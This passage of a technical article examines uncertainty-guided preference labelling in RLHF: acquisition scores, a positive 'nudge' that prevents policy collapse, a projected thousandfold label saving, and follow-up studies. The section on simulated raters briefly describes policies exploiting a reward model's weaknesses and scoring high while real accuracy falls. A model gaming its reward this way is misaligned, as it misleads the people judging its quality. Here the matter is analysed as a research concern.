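In the second pair, the predictions differ from their mean by 0.35, −0.35, 0.15 and −0.15. The variance, which is the average of the squares of these differences, is 0.0725. Like BALD, the variance separates two pairs whose mean predictions are both close to one half.

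Suppose the rater prefers "positive", and training moves the four predictions to 0.92, 0.60, 0.82 and 0.70. The variance falls to 0.0146, a fifth of what it was, so similar pairs drop down the ranking before the next batch. Updating the networks this often keeps the acquisition scores from going far out of date.

Asghari and colleagues used the reward model's initial parameters to produce their published examples. The small networks were still random then, so their disagreement depended mainly on how differently the backbone represented the two responses. So early in training, the rule amounts to picking dissimilar responses, and a simpler test of dissimilarity might bring some of the same benefit.

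Variance also doesn't measure quality, so the rule can use a label on two poor responses. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* concludes that uncertainty is most worth reducing in the regions that good policies are likely to visit. Sampling candidates from the current policy helps with this, since they are at least responses it might give.

In an earlier study from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues got their best results from a different rule, double Thompson sampling. It draws two reward functions at random from the uncertainty model and compares the response that each scores highest. This concentrates comparisons on responses that might be the best. The earlier study updated only the reward model, and the 2026 win-rate comparison doesn't include double Thompson sampling, so it is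 unclear which rule suits a changing policy better.

Sampling 16 responses instead of two raises the chance that a one-in-a-thousand answer is among the candidates from 0.2% to 1.6%, but the policy has to generate 1,024 responses for every 64 labels.

### The affirmative nudge

In online training, the policy was known to improve for a while and then get rapidly worse, a problem Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". They prevented it by adding a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal.

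Their policy update is a variation of REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a response more likely when its signal is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the signal is a response's predicted chance of winning minus one half, and the nudge is 0.05 (both are invented for this example):

| Predicted chance of winning | Signal | Signal with nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
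| 52% | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 48% | −0.02 | 0.03 |
| 20% | −0.30 | −0.25 |

The nudge strengthens the push towards good responses and weakens the push away from bad ones, so a response that is only slightly worse than its rival becomes a little more likely instead of less likely.

Asghari and colleagues report that the nudge works but don't explain the collapse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) offers a possible reason, based on training with responses from an older policy. In that setting, REINFORCE adds up the logarithms of the good responses' probabilities and subtracts those of the bad ones. Raising a good response's probability from 20% to 100% improves this total by 1.6, and no further gain is possible. Lowering a bad response's probability from 1% to one in a million improves the total by 9.2, and lowering it further always adds more. Continuing to push these probabilities down can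 eventually damage the model's other outputs.

The same paper finds that early stopping, a KL penalty or a suitable baseline (a number subtracted from every reward) can reduce the damage. All three work by partly or wholly ignoring bad responses, which limits how much the policy can learn from old data. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies the baseline and describes how lowering it emphasizes high-reward responses. Adding 0.05 to every signal is the same as lowering the baseline by 0.05. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) separates positive and negative feedback so that a team can control each one.

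This explanation fits the DeepMind experiment only in part, because its responses came from the current policy. If the update used random draws from that policy, a constant would make no difference on average. Suppose the policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A unit push towards whatever it writes raises A's logit by 0.2 in 80% of cases and lowers it by 0.8 in the other 20%, so these changes average to zero. But the researchers trained on the two highest-ranked and two lowest-ranked responses to each prompt. These are not random draws, so the pushes need not cancel.

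Other training runs have collapsed in a similar way. In *ASymPO* (2026), two of five methods for training a small model on mathematics reached high rewards early, but their rewards then fell almost to zero, while the other three methods stayed stable. In that experiment, the responses could come from a slightly older policy, as they can whenever generation and training run at the same time.

### From a tenfold gain to a projected thousandfold gain

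The comparison between 20,000 and 200,000 labels is a measured result. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels collected their way would match one billion collected offline, a gain of 1,000 times. They obtained this figure by fitting a curve to each procedure's win rate after $n$ labels and extending it:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ differ between procedures. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels $m$ that match $n$ information-directed ones:

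$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{info}}}\right)^{b_{\text{info}}/b_{\text{off}}}$$

The projection is therefore very sensitive to the ratio of the two exponents. The measured and projected figures together imply a ratio of about 2.18. Keeping the measured tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and changing only the ratio gives these results:

| Ratio of exponents | Offline labels matched by one million | Gain |
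|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | 71 |
| 1.8 | 230 million | 230 |
| 2.18 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 billion | 3,500 |

Aouad and colleagues found that quality rises very slowly with more labels on one policy's answers. This gives some reason to expect the offline procedure to fall further behind and the gain to grow, but it doesn't support the projected size of the gain.

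The formula also assumes that both win rates eventually approach 100%. They can't if the starting model already answers some prompts as well as possible. If the starting model already gets a one-word answer right, for example, the best achievable win rate on that prompt is about 50%. If 10% of prompts were like this, the overall win rate could not exceed 95%, and the fitted curves would be wrong as they neared that limit.

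One million labels would also require either more prompts or five labels for each of the existing 200,000. With the same prompts, the billion offline labels would come to 5,000 per prompt.

### Simulated raters and fixed prompts

The simulated rater has the same role as the gold reward in the overoptimisation experiments. Because it both supplied the labels and judged the results, the win rates measure how quickly each procedure learned this rater's preferences, which is a fair basis for comparing the four procedures. But if the rater has a weakness that people don't share, such as favouring confident explanations, a policy that exploits it will score better.

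Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, show how misleading such scores can be. When they trained policies on the judgements of a weak reward model, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons as judged by that model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%. A rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro is much harder to exploit, so this result is a reason to check for the problem, not evidence that it occurred. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the offline policy gets a walking-distance problem wrong and the information-directed policy solves it, but they chose their examples to be simple and extreme.

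The saving could also be smaller with human raters, because the selected pairs differ in substance and some consist of two long explanations that take time to compare. If an expert needed ten minutes for each selected pair and five for an ordinary one, labeling 20,000 selected pairs would take about 3,300 hours and labeling 200,000 ordinary pairs about 16,700, so a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in time.

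The prompts came from a fixed set, so the experiment did not test outside drift. The algorithm chose only among responses and labelled every prompt it drew. Asghari and colleagues suggest prompt selection as a direction for further research.

### Later tests of selective labelling

No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), cites the DeepMind result but doesn't rerun it. It uses an ensemble to determine which prompts need an outside label. The policy generates 20 responses to a prompt, and each network in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. If the votes are widely split, a reward model, standing in for a human, labels a pair of responses. Otherwise, the ensemble labels the pair on which it is most confident.

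The ensemble's own labels train only the policy, because training the ensemble on them could reinforce its mistakes. The method recalculates the threshold between split and agreed votes for each batch, so the threshold changes with the policy and the ensemble.

A separate judge scored the policies on AlpacaEval 2, so the results are a useful check on the problem of using one rater for both training labels and evaluation. The table gives length-corrected win rates, with the number of outside labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose pairs but not prompts.

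| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 12.9% (64,000) | 8.8% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |
| COPO, adapted | 12.5% (64,000) | 11.1% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| SEA | 14.2% (45,300) | 11.5% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| AERO | 15.3% (31,500) | 11.7% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO performed about as well as SEA or better with roughly a third fewer labels. Its advantage over plain online DPO was larger. On the 8-billion-parameter model, AERO reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, slightly higher than online DPO reached with 38,400, although this comparison rests on one run of each.

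Singhal and colleagues also ran the control that the DeepMind curves lack. They sent the same share of prompts for outside labels but picked them at random, keeping everything else the same. On the smaller Llama model, AERO did better than this control in all three paired runs, so choosing which prompts to label helped.

Oh and colleagues found no such benefit in online DPO. Their rule picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It did not consistently improve the win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some severe losses of general ability in Gemma-2B, the most fragile of their models.

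The two selection rules are nearly opposite, which may explain the different results. A large difference in implied reward means the policy is already confident about which response is better, so the label will usually confirm what it has learned. Ensemble disagreement selects pairs for which the better response is still uncertain. A team copying the DeepMind procedure therefore can't substitute whatever uncertainty score is easiest to compute, and should run a random-selection control with the same label budget.
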